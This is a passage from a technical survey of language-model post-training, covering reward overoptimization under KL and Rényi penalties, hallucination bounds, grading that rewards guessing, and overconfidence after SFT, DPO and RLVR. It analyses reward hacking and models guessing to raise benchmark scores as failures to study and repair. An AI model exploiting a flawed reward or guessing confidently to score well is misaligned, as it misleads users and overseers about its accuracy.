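| 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

If the reward signal overrates the flawed response by 1.2, that response ranks highest, and stronger optimization keeps making the results worse. If the overrating is only 0.8, the sound response still ranks highest, so as optimization gets stronger the loss peaks and then falls almost to zero.

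### Where the KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is meant to limit the harm from errors like these. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that it can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

Suppose a response from the starting model has a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Responses scoring above 10,000 are then one in a hundred million. A fine-tuned model that produces them one time in a thousand has an average reward about 20 higher, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.01. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, making these responses equally frequent would require a divergence of about 10. Heavy tails such as $1/t^2$ also make the normalizing term $Z$ in the reweighting formula infinite, so the usual optimum does not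 exist.

In the worst case, the measured reward rises without limit while the model stays almost identical to its starting point and is no more useful. Flaws from pretraining would then survive despite excellent training curves. Kwa and colleagues proved that such models exist, but did not prove that training would find them. They also proved that a weaker penalty leads to arbitrarily good outcomes if true quality can be arbitrarily high and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. However, they doubt that real errors are independent.

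In tests of two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the tests also included a search for token sequences with extreme rewards. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.4. Capping the reward rules out this failure but does not correct a moderate, systematic bias such as raters' preference for agreement.

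### Reward ensembles and Rényi penalties

Averaging several reward models should help if they make different mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, with $n$ independently drawn reward models, the true reward after optimization approaches its ideal value at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that errors average to zero across reward models. Biases inherited from the pretrained model or introduced by raters violate the second assumption. If each model has a shared error of 0.3 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4, the typical error is 0.5 for one model and 0.35 for the average of five, and it never falls below 0.3 however many models are averaged.

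Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models did better than single ones, and that ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Because every member made the same mistake, summaries became too short when the reward measured factual consistency and too long when it measured quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Combining reward models from different families might cancel some differences, such as the one between Llama and Gemma, but not a bias that all of them learned from similar web text or the same raters.

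Another reply is to replace the KL penalty with one that reacts more strongly to large increases in probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order α above 1:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

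The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At order 2 it equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$, so limiting it also limits the coverage coefficient, provided the reward model learned from the starting model's responses to similar prompts. In the example with rewards above 10,000, the order-2 divergence is 4.6, while the KL divergence is 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a limit on this divergence keeps the gain in measured reward finite for many heavy-tailed rewards. Their theorem covers tails that shrink at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$, which excludes power laws such as $1/t^2$. It limits how much the measured reward can inflate but does not guarantee that the true reward improves. A similar guarantee holds for best-of-N, where reward grows no faster than about $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$.

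Common reward models appear light-tailed, so the team made rewards heavy-tailed artificially to test the solution. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on rewards raised to powers as high as 10, which keeps their order but exaggerates the extremes. A separate, stronger reward model served as the true reward. Under the KL penalty, the true reward did not rise consistently with the measured one. The two rose together more consistently under higher-order Rényi penalties.

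A Rényi penalty of order 2 can also eliminate flawed responses, whereas KL-regularized training can only make them rarer. The best solution makes each response's probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\max(0,\, r(x,y)-t)$, where the threshold $t$ depends on how much divergence the developer allows. Responses that score below $t$ get zero probability, including sound but unusual answers that the reward model underrates.

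## Factual errors that pretraining makes likely and post-training can keep

Factual errors are a good test case for the formulas so far, because theory also predicts how often a base model should make them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed that a base model will generate plausible falsehoods, which they call hallucinations, even if its training data contain no falsehoods. They also argued that the usual way of grading models works against removing these errors in post-training. When they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, though his birthday is in autumn.

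### Why true training data are not enough

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and a model that predicts well can still generate false statements. Suppose a sentence gives the birthday of someone the training data never mentioned. The best prediction spreads probability evenly over 365 dates, for a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. A model that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the other 1% evenly over the dates has a loss of about 10.5, because the sentence does give a date. Pretraining therefore favours the even spread, but a model that generates a birthday from it is wrong 364 times in 365.

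Kalai and colleagues generalize this by relating generation to an easier task, judging whether a given output is valid. Divide all plausible outputs into valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. Then build a test in which half the examples come from the training data, which are all valid by assumption, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any base model can act as the judge. It accepts an output if it gives that output a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and otherwise rejects it. Writing $p$ for the training distribution and $\hat p$ for the base model, the bound is

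$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

- $\text{err} = \hat p(\mathcal{E})$ is the probability that the base model generates an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test examples that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
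- $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$ is the calibration term, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of outputs that the judge accepts. It compares how often the model generates such outputs with how often they occur in the training data.

The proof starts from the fact that twice the judge's error rate equals the share of valid examples it rejects, $1 - p(\mathcal{A})$, plus the share of errors it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the model generates accepted errors with probability at least equal to the second share. The model also generates rejected outputs with probability $1 - \hat p(\mathcal{A})$. At most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that probability can be on valid outputs, because each rejected output has a probability of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ or less, so the rest is on errors. Replacing $\hat p(\mathcal{A})$ with $p(\mathcal{A})$ lowers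 the total by at most $\delta$, which gives the bound.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model generated accepted outputs too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a common factor and renormalizing would reduce the loss, and $\delta$ is the size of the slope of the loss with respect to that factor. Kalai and colleagues call $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration, but it compares the model with its training text rather than the model's confidence with its accuracy.

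When the model answers prompts, the ratio term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is about 0.0055. For the person missing from the data, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every response and is wrong on half the test, and $\delta$ is zero. The lower bound on the error rate is then 99.45%, and the actual rate is 99.73%.

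### Facts that appear only once

To predict the error rate over many birthday questions, we need to know how many are about people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the facts that appear exactly once. If we remove one birthday statement from the corpus at random, the chance that no other statement gives that person's birthday equals the share of statements that have no duplicate. A new question is much like the removed statement, so about the same share of new questions will be about people whose birthdays are missing.

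Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected this estimate to language models. They considered text generated without a prompt and facts that no rule can predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it writes. The 2025 paper extended the result to prompts and to models that can say "I don't know". With $N$ training examples, of which a share $s$ are answers that appear exactly once, it proved that

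$$\text{err} \ge s - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N}$$

with a probability of at least 99%, where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays).

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. For a calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum falls further below 20% as the corpus shrinks, from 18% with 100 million birthday statements to less than 8% with one million. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model achieves an error rate close to 20%, so the estimate is nearly exact for the best such model.

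The 20% refers to statements, not people. If a corpus contains 1,000 statements, 800 about 50 celebrities and 200 about 200 people who appear once each, then four fifths of the people appear once. The predicted error rate is still 20%, because only 200 of the 1,000 statements are about them. The model may have memorized those 200 people, so the theory doesn't predict that it will get them wrong. The unavoidable errors concern people who never appear in the corpus. The prediction also assumes that users ask about people as often as the corpus mentions them, so a genealogist asking about obscure families should expect many more errors.

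More data may not help much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural datasets a constant share of items appears only once however large the dataset grows, and developers deliberately remove duplicates. The theory does not explain errors in arithmetic or on facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published papers. Models have still invented many references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

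*Innovation* (2026) points out that the original theory's bound becomes empty once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless we add an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over unseen facts. The birthday theorem avoids this problem because its ratio term is 2/364 whatever the size of the corpus, but it makes the strong assumption that correct answers are random and independent across questions. Real facts often come with clues, such as a person's name when the question is where they were born.

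Kalai and colleagues' general bound also covers errors on questions that do have a pattern. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Post-training has reduced some of the errors that base models copy from their data, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. These should be easier to correct than errors about a missing birthday, since the base model can usually already produce the correction.

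### How a model can escape the bound

The bound applies only to models that stay close to the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. In the birthday example, a model that always declines to answer has an error rate of zero. This is consistent with the bound because the training text always gives a date, so $\delta$ rises to 1.

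Pretraining penalizes this mismatch, but post-training does not have to. Even the KL penalty is not much of an obstacle, since raising "I don't know" from 0.1% to 99% of responses to a question requires a divergence of about 6.8, well within the range of Bai and colleagues' RLHF runs. But a model can also move away from the training distribution by becoming more confident in its wrong answers, so moving away is not enough by itself to reduce factual errors.

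### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a 30% chance of being correct, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns none. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, guessing earns $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ points on average, so declining is better.

To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of an answer with confidence $q$ is then

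$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q > t$.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guess only above | Expected score of guessing at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 |

(Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, and the tenth could score "I don't know" below a reasonable answer that contained falsehoods. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that expresses uncertainty. They doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would remove this advantage. They want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions, because the right amount of caution depends on its size.

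This argument about incentives shows that guessing raises scores, but not that developers train their models to guess, since they could ignore the leaderboards. The argument is stronger when the same grading is also the training reward, as it is in much RLVR.

Suppose the starting model never answers a certain question correctly, inventing an answer 90% of the time and declining 10% of the time. Under right-or-wrong rewards, both responses earn zero, so the reweighting formula leaves the invention rate at 90%. If an invented answer is instead penalized one point, the optimal model at λ = 0.5 declines 45% of the time. On questions the model sometimes gets right, right-or-wrong rewards make declining rarer, because they shift probability from both declining and wrong answers to correct ones. If that habit carries over to questions the model cannot answer, it will invent answers more often than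 before, amplifying the original flaw.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar case about training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Any response without a matching number gets zero reward, and the paper argues that no reward signal affects declining to answer at all. This understates the problem for GRPO, because a response that declines scores below the group average and becomes less likely whenever another response in the group is correct.

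### Training with a reward for declining

Experiments support this part of the argument. *KARL* (2026) trained models on short factual questions with right-or-wrong rewards. Accuracy rose, including on kinds of questions not in the training set, but the models completely stopped abstaining and hallucinated at high rates.

In *KARL*'s experiments, the obvious fix of giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error often made models abstain on every question. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contained only errors and abstentions, so abstaining was the best response available, and the models learned to abstain before they could become more accurate. This resembles coverage collapse because abstention, a mediocre response, displaces correct answers, which are better but rarer.

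*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) had more success with a moderate reward for "I don't know". The reward substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The two results may be compatible. Giving $a$ points for declining and 0 for an error sets the same confidence threshold for answering as giving 0 for declining and a penalty of $a/(1-a)$ for an error. *KARL*'s fixed scheme therefore corresponds to a reward of 0.5 for declining, which is generous for a model that is usually wrong.

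These experiments show that the reward can determine whether a model guesses. They don't show how much of the guessing in released models comes from the reward, since other parts of post-training can also teach guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on facts new to the model first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

### Errors on facts the model can recall

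Better grading helps only if a model is less confident when it is wrong, and some errors do not come from missing knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions, eight model configurations from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

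The team found similar failures in everyday choices. In one example, the model must say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 similar questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to pretraining. They argue that a common association, such as the one between short distances and walking, outweighs the detail that matters. Their theorem derives this from relative frequencies, but it assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative likelihood of the two candidates. That is close to assuming that the detail has no effect on the model's answer. They also tested released models, so the results cannot show whether post-training made the errors more or less common.

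The findings limit what the once-seen estimate can explain, but they don't contradict the general bound, which allows for a model that judges validity badly. They matter more for the remedy, because a penalty designed to stop guesses below 75% confidence won't stop a model that is 90% confident that one should walk to the car wash. Declining to answer would also be a poor outcome when the model has all the facts it needs.

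### How often released models guess

Released models differ enormously in how often they decline. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

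This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, out of the times it doesn't give a correct one, so even a very accurate model can have a high rate. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and the other one wrongly would have a rate of 100%.

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining these figures gives approximate results per 100 questions for three of the models:

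| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| Wrong | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Declined or partly right | 17 | 37 | 50 |
| Score if an error costs 1 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| Score if an error costs 9 | −91 | 16 | 29 |

Which model looks best depends on the grading, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. Claude Opus 5.5 is ahead if only correct answers count, Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for an error is one point, and Gemini 4 Argon if the penalty is nine.

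A model can have a lower rate without being less accurate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was four points higher. But on the current version of the test, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59%, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra.

Leaderboards have also begun to penalize guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the firm's main index and a low hallucination rate for another 5%. With these weights, a guess can be expected to raise the score of a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results only if the model is more than about 58% confident. For a model with Claude Opus 5.5's results, the threshold is about 84%. Cutting GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate from 59% to 11% without changing its accuracy would add 2.4 points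 to its index score. But it ranked second overall even with the higher rate, so the incentive is still weak compared with the rest of the index.

The rates do not directly measure guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a model that answers wrongly may be repeating a common misconception rather than guessing at random. The rates also depend on which questions the test includes. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a 15% rate for that model on an earlier version of the test. The rate fell to 4% after the firm removed questions that had become too easy, while GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed.

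The figures also do not isolate post-training as the cause of the differences. The models come from different developers and had different pretraining, and each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly. Without scores for the corresponding base models, a rate of 59% could mean that post-training preserved, strengthened or greatly reduced a model's tendency to guess.

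## Why post-trained models become overconfident

Base models give most of their factual errors a low probability, so developers can flag them for checking. After post-training, models often give similar errors a probability close to 100%. Most of the evidence for this change, unlike the leaderboard figures for released models, comes from comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model.

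### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Miscalibration raises the pretraining loss, even though pretraining does not reward calibration directly. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a large group of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Counting only whether the top answer is right, the average loss is $-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$. Lowering the confidence to 60% across the group would reduce the loss to 0.673 without any new knowledge. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) argues that pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement, so base models should usually be calibrated.

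To apply this to free-form answers, confidence has to be independent of wording, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Let $B_x$ be a function that sorts responses to question $x$ into classes with the same meaning. The probability of class $k$ is the total probability of the responses in it:

$$P_B(k\mid x) = \sum_{y:\,B_x(y)=k}\pi(y\mid x).$$

The semantic confidence $c(x)$ is the probability of the most likely class, $k^*(x)$. A model is semantically calibrated if, at every confidence level $q$,

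$$P\big(k^*(x)\text{ is correct}\mid c(x)=q\big)=q.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model meets this condition exactly when its loss cannot be lowered by rescaling the probabilities of the responses in the top class and then renormalizing. The scaling factor must be the same for every response in that class and depend only on the semantic confidence. In the example, a factor of 0.64 turns 70% into 60%.

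The rest of the argument is less secure. A language model writes one token at a time, so it must start making the adjustment at the first token, which requires it to estimate how its eventual answers will divide between classes. The team proved that the adjustment is simple to represent if the model can make this estimate, but had to assume that the model learns the adjustment during pretraining. The argument also requires the questions to resemble the pretraining data. A base model that has read a myth many times can match its corpus perfectly and still be overconfident on questions about that myth.

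### Three predictions and one exception among base models

The theory leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, in a word or a sentence. Models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR may not be calibrated, because those objectives do not reward matching the distribution of the data. Writing out reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought) can break calibration even in a base model, because the model often cannot predict its final answer at the first token.

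Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, usually with the help of another language model. They measured semantic confidence as the share of responses in the largest group.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and these were typically overconfident. In one lineage built on Mistral-7B, the DPO model was much worse calibrated than the base or SFT model.

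With chain-of-thought, base models were poorly calibrated on mathematics because they were underconfident. Suppose that on every problem, 60% of a model's solutions reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones. The most common answer is then always right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%.

A further experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. Models whose adapters predicted this distribution more accurately were better calibrated. This result supports the mechanism more strongly than the finding that base models are generally well calibrated, because it helps explain which base models are not.

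### Confident errors before and after post-training

Huang and colleagues tested five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

| Model | Confident errors | Increase | Confident answers that were wrong | Accuracy |
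|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14× | 3.9% → 24.8% | 52.3% → 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35× | 2.6% → 25.6% | 45.9% → 37.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 16× | 2.6% → 10.7% | 55.3% → 45.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10× | 3.2% → 10.5% | 57.7% → 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 20× | 3.7% → 23.5% | 51.0% → 43.4% |

The fourth column, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers, is the fairest measure. If a model is calibrated, at most 5% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence or more should be wrong. All five base models stay within that limit, and all five post-trained models exceed it by a factor of two to five. The increases in the third column are larger partly because post-training made the models more confident in general. The number of confident right answers also rose, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6.

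Sampling the model again rarely exposes these errors. At a temperature of 0.7, the post-trained version of Mistral-7B repeated the same wrong answer about 68% of the time and gave the right one in only about 7% of samples. Methods that look for disagreement between samples therefore find little of it.

The direction of the change is more reliable than the exact multiples. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in this comparison, but the paper's breakdown by dataset shows it rising for every pair it covers. The LLaMA-3.1-8B base model makes 38, 23 or 63 confident errors depending on the table, and Qwen3-8B's increase is 35-fold in one table and tenfold in another. Because the base models make so few confident errors, small changes in procedure can change the ratio greatly.

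The team scored answers by matching strings against lists of accepted names, which can mark a correct answer wrong if its format changes. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were wrong, so string matching cannot explain the main result. It could still explain some of the fall in accuracy, because the annotators did not check the less confident answers.

### The contribution of the chat template

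The chat template accounts for part of the increase, as the earlier comparison of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B showed. Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with and without the template. The base model made 92 confident errors, while the post-trained model made 924 with the template and 378 without it, so removing the template eliminated about two thirds of the increase. The paper describes the prompts for the base model and the post-trained model without its template as identical, but the printed prompts differ. The base model's prompt includes an instruction and two worked examples, while the post-trained model's contains only the question.

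In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effects of post-training and the template more cleanly. They gave six base models and their post-trained versions the same plain prompt, then tested the post-trained versions again with the template. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, post-training alone raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on average, and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the template.

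By this measure, the template accounts for about a sixth of the damage on average, but about half in Llama 3.1 8B. A count of errors made with more than 95% confidence is probably more sensitive to the template than an average, because a shift from 94% to 96% adds an error to the count. In both studies, a substantial part of the overconfidence remains in the weights.

### Which stage adds the most

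Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B, has public checkpoints from every stage. Huang and colleagues put the same 22,267 questions to each.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of all answers | Share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 0.28% | 4.1% |
| SFT | 258 | 1.16% | 8.0% |
| DPO | 621 | 2.79% | 11.6% |
| RLVR | 852 | 3.83% | 13.5% |

SFT caused the largest proportional rise in confident errors and DPO the largest absolute one. The answers were about three tokens long at every stage, and the confidence score, a geometric mean of token probabilities, depends on length. A three-token name reaches 95% confidence if its first token has a probability of 86% and the other two are certain. A full sentence contains many words that the model could have chosen differently, which lowers the mean. In a Mistral-7B lineage whose SFT model answered in sentences, confident errors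 fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. With the threshold lowered to 80%, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that much of the loss of calibration had occurred by the end of SFT. On TriviaQA, OLMo 2 7B had an expected calibration error of 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR.

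The theory does not easily explain these results, because SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. The apparent overconfidence may come from how confidence is measured. Suppose a base model answers "Paris" 60% of the time and "It's Paris" 30% of the time. Its semantic confidence, which counts both wordings, is 90%, but its confidence in the most common wording is only 60%. An SFT model that always answers in one word could give "Paris" 90%, so its token-based confidence would rise while its semantic confidence stayed the same.

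The training data are probably a second reason. SFT can be expected to calibrate a model only on questions like its training examples, and a general set of instructions and good answers is not much like a quiz about obscure people.

### Why preference training keeps widening the gap

For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, let Δ be the amount by which DPO has widened the gap between them:

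$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}.$$

With $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, the loss for the pair and its slope are

$$L = -\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

The slope is negative for every finite Δ, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, though by less as Δ grows. At β = 0.1, the slope's size is 0.05 when Δ is 0, about 0.012 when Δ is 20 and about 0.0007 when Δ is 50.

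Huang and colleagues point out that this holds whether or not the model has learned the relevant fact. Suppose the two responses give different birthdays for a person who never appears in the pretraining data. The starting model has no information about which date is correct, yet training keeps favouring the chosen one for as long as it runs.

The gap $\Delta$ can grow without limit because preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, and with a single label the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. If raters split 60–40 over a pair and the dataset included all their votes, the loss would reach its minimum at $\Delta = \ln(1.5)/0.1 \approx 4.1$.

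This argument applies to the training pairs and does not prove that the model will become more confident on new questions, which depends on how the training generalizes. To test this, the team trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on 3,000 pairs. Confident errors barely changed after one pass through the data, from 1,615 to 1,630, but reached 2,409 after eight. A smaller β also produced more confident errors after one pass, with 1,701 at β = 0.05 compared with 1,595 at β = 0.2. Qwen3-8B was an exception, since DPO did not steadily widen its top token's lead.

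Widening gaps are therefore a plausible cause, but a short DPO run on a model that is already overconfident adds little to its overconfidence. The reward can also contribute. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models used with PPO often score confident responses higher, whether or not the responses are correct.

### Overconfidence from verifiable rewards

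RLVR can make a model overconfident even though its reward depends on whether the answer is correct. A model gets the most reward on a training question by putting all its probability on correct answers, so it gains nothing by keeping some doubt. This is harmless on questions it always gets right, but not if training makes the model more certain of its top answer on every question, including those it gets wrong. That seems to have happened with the chess puzzles, where a correct reward reinforced wrong moves.

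In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and measured how its confidence changed on the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of the calibration error that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Qwen3-8B was already post-trained, so most of its overconfidence was there before this run began.

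According to the theory, the best model under such a reward gives a single response a probability of 1. That claim is too strong, because a model that splits its probability between two correct responses gets the same reward.

Ma and colleagues also argue that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. Right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so an update that makes right answers more common also raises average confidence, which is already too high. In their proof, they treat accuracy as fixed when deriving how to close the gap between confidence and accuracy. But a rise in accuracy also narrows that gap, so the conflict may be weaker than the proof suggests. In their experiments, two earlier methods that add a calibration term to the training objective improved calibration but lost some accuracy.

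### More confidence in its own answers

Post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question, put a proposed answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to "true", a percentage it stated, and a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

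On average, confidence was 16, 18 and 27 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The same pattern appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions. With GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

This does not contradict the evidence on sycophancy, because the user in this test supplied an answer without claiming to believe it. In the multiple-choice test, the model's "own answer" was not always one it would have chosen. The researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn one after another, so they measured the effect of apparent authorship.

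A model's confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the total was 198% to 315% when the answers appeared in the assistant's message and 135% to 243% when they appeared in the user's. The researchers suggest moving the model's answer into a user message before asking about it, which lowered expected calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average. But confidence was far too high in both positions, so anything that lowered it across the board would reduce this error, and the improvement does not show that the model has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

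### An inherited error with new certainty

Post-training introduces overconfidence that the five base models did not have. Those models did make some confident errors, and post-training increases the number, but even a calibrated model should be wrong on about one in 20 of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. Only errors above that expected rate count as overconfidence, and the base models had no such excess.

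The wrong beliefs behind this overconfidence seem to be mostly inherited from pretraining. Huang and colleagues classed 44% of the 500 cases they checked as confusions with a close neighbour and 32% as substitutions of a better-known or more typical item. Such associations most likely come from pretraining text. For example, Qwen3-8B named Ian Fleming, rather than John le Carré, as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* with 99.5% confidence. It also named Saskatoon, Saskatchewan's largest city, as the province's capital instead of Regina.

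*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B question by question on MMLU, reading off each version's provisional answer at every layer. When the two versions agreed on the final answer, their layers also gave similar predictions, and only the final confidence was inflated, which the paper calls confidence drift. When the final answers differed, the predictions diverged sharply at an intermediate layer, which the paper calls process drift.

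When a post-trained model repeats its base model's error with a certainty the base model lacked, the change is confidence drift. If the base model did not make the error, process drift is involved, and both the belief and the certainty are new. Luo and colleagues sorted questions by whether the two models agreed, not by whether their answers were correct, so their results do not show how many confident errors are of each type.

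### Repairs

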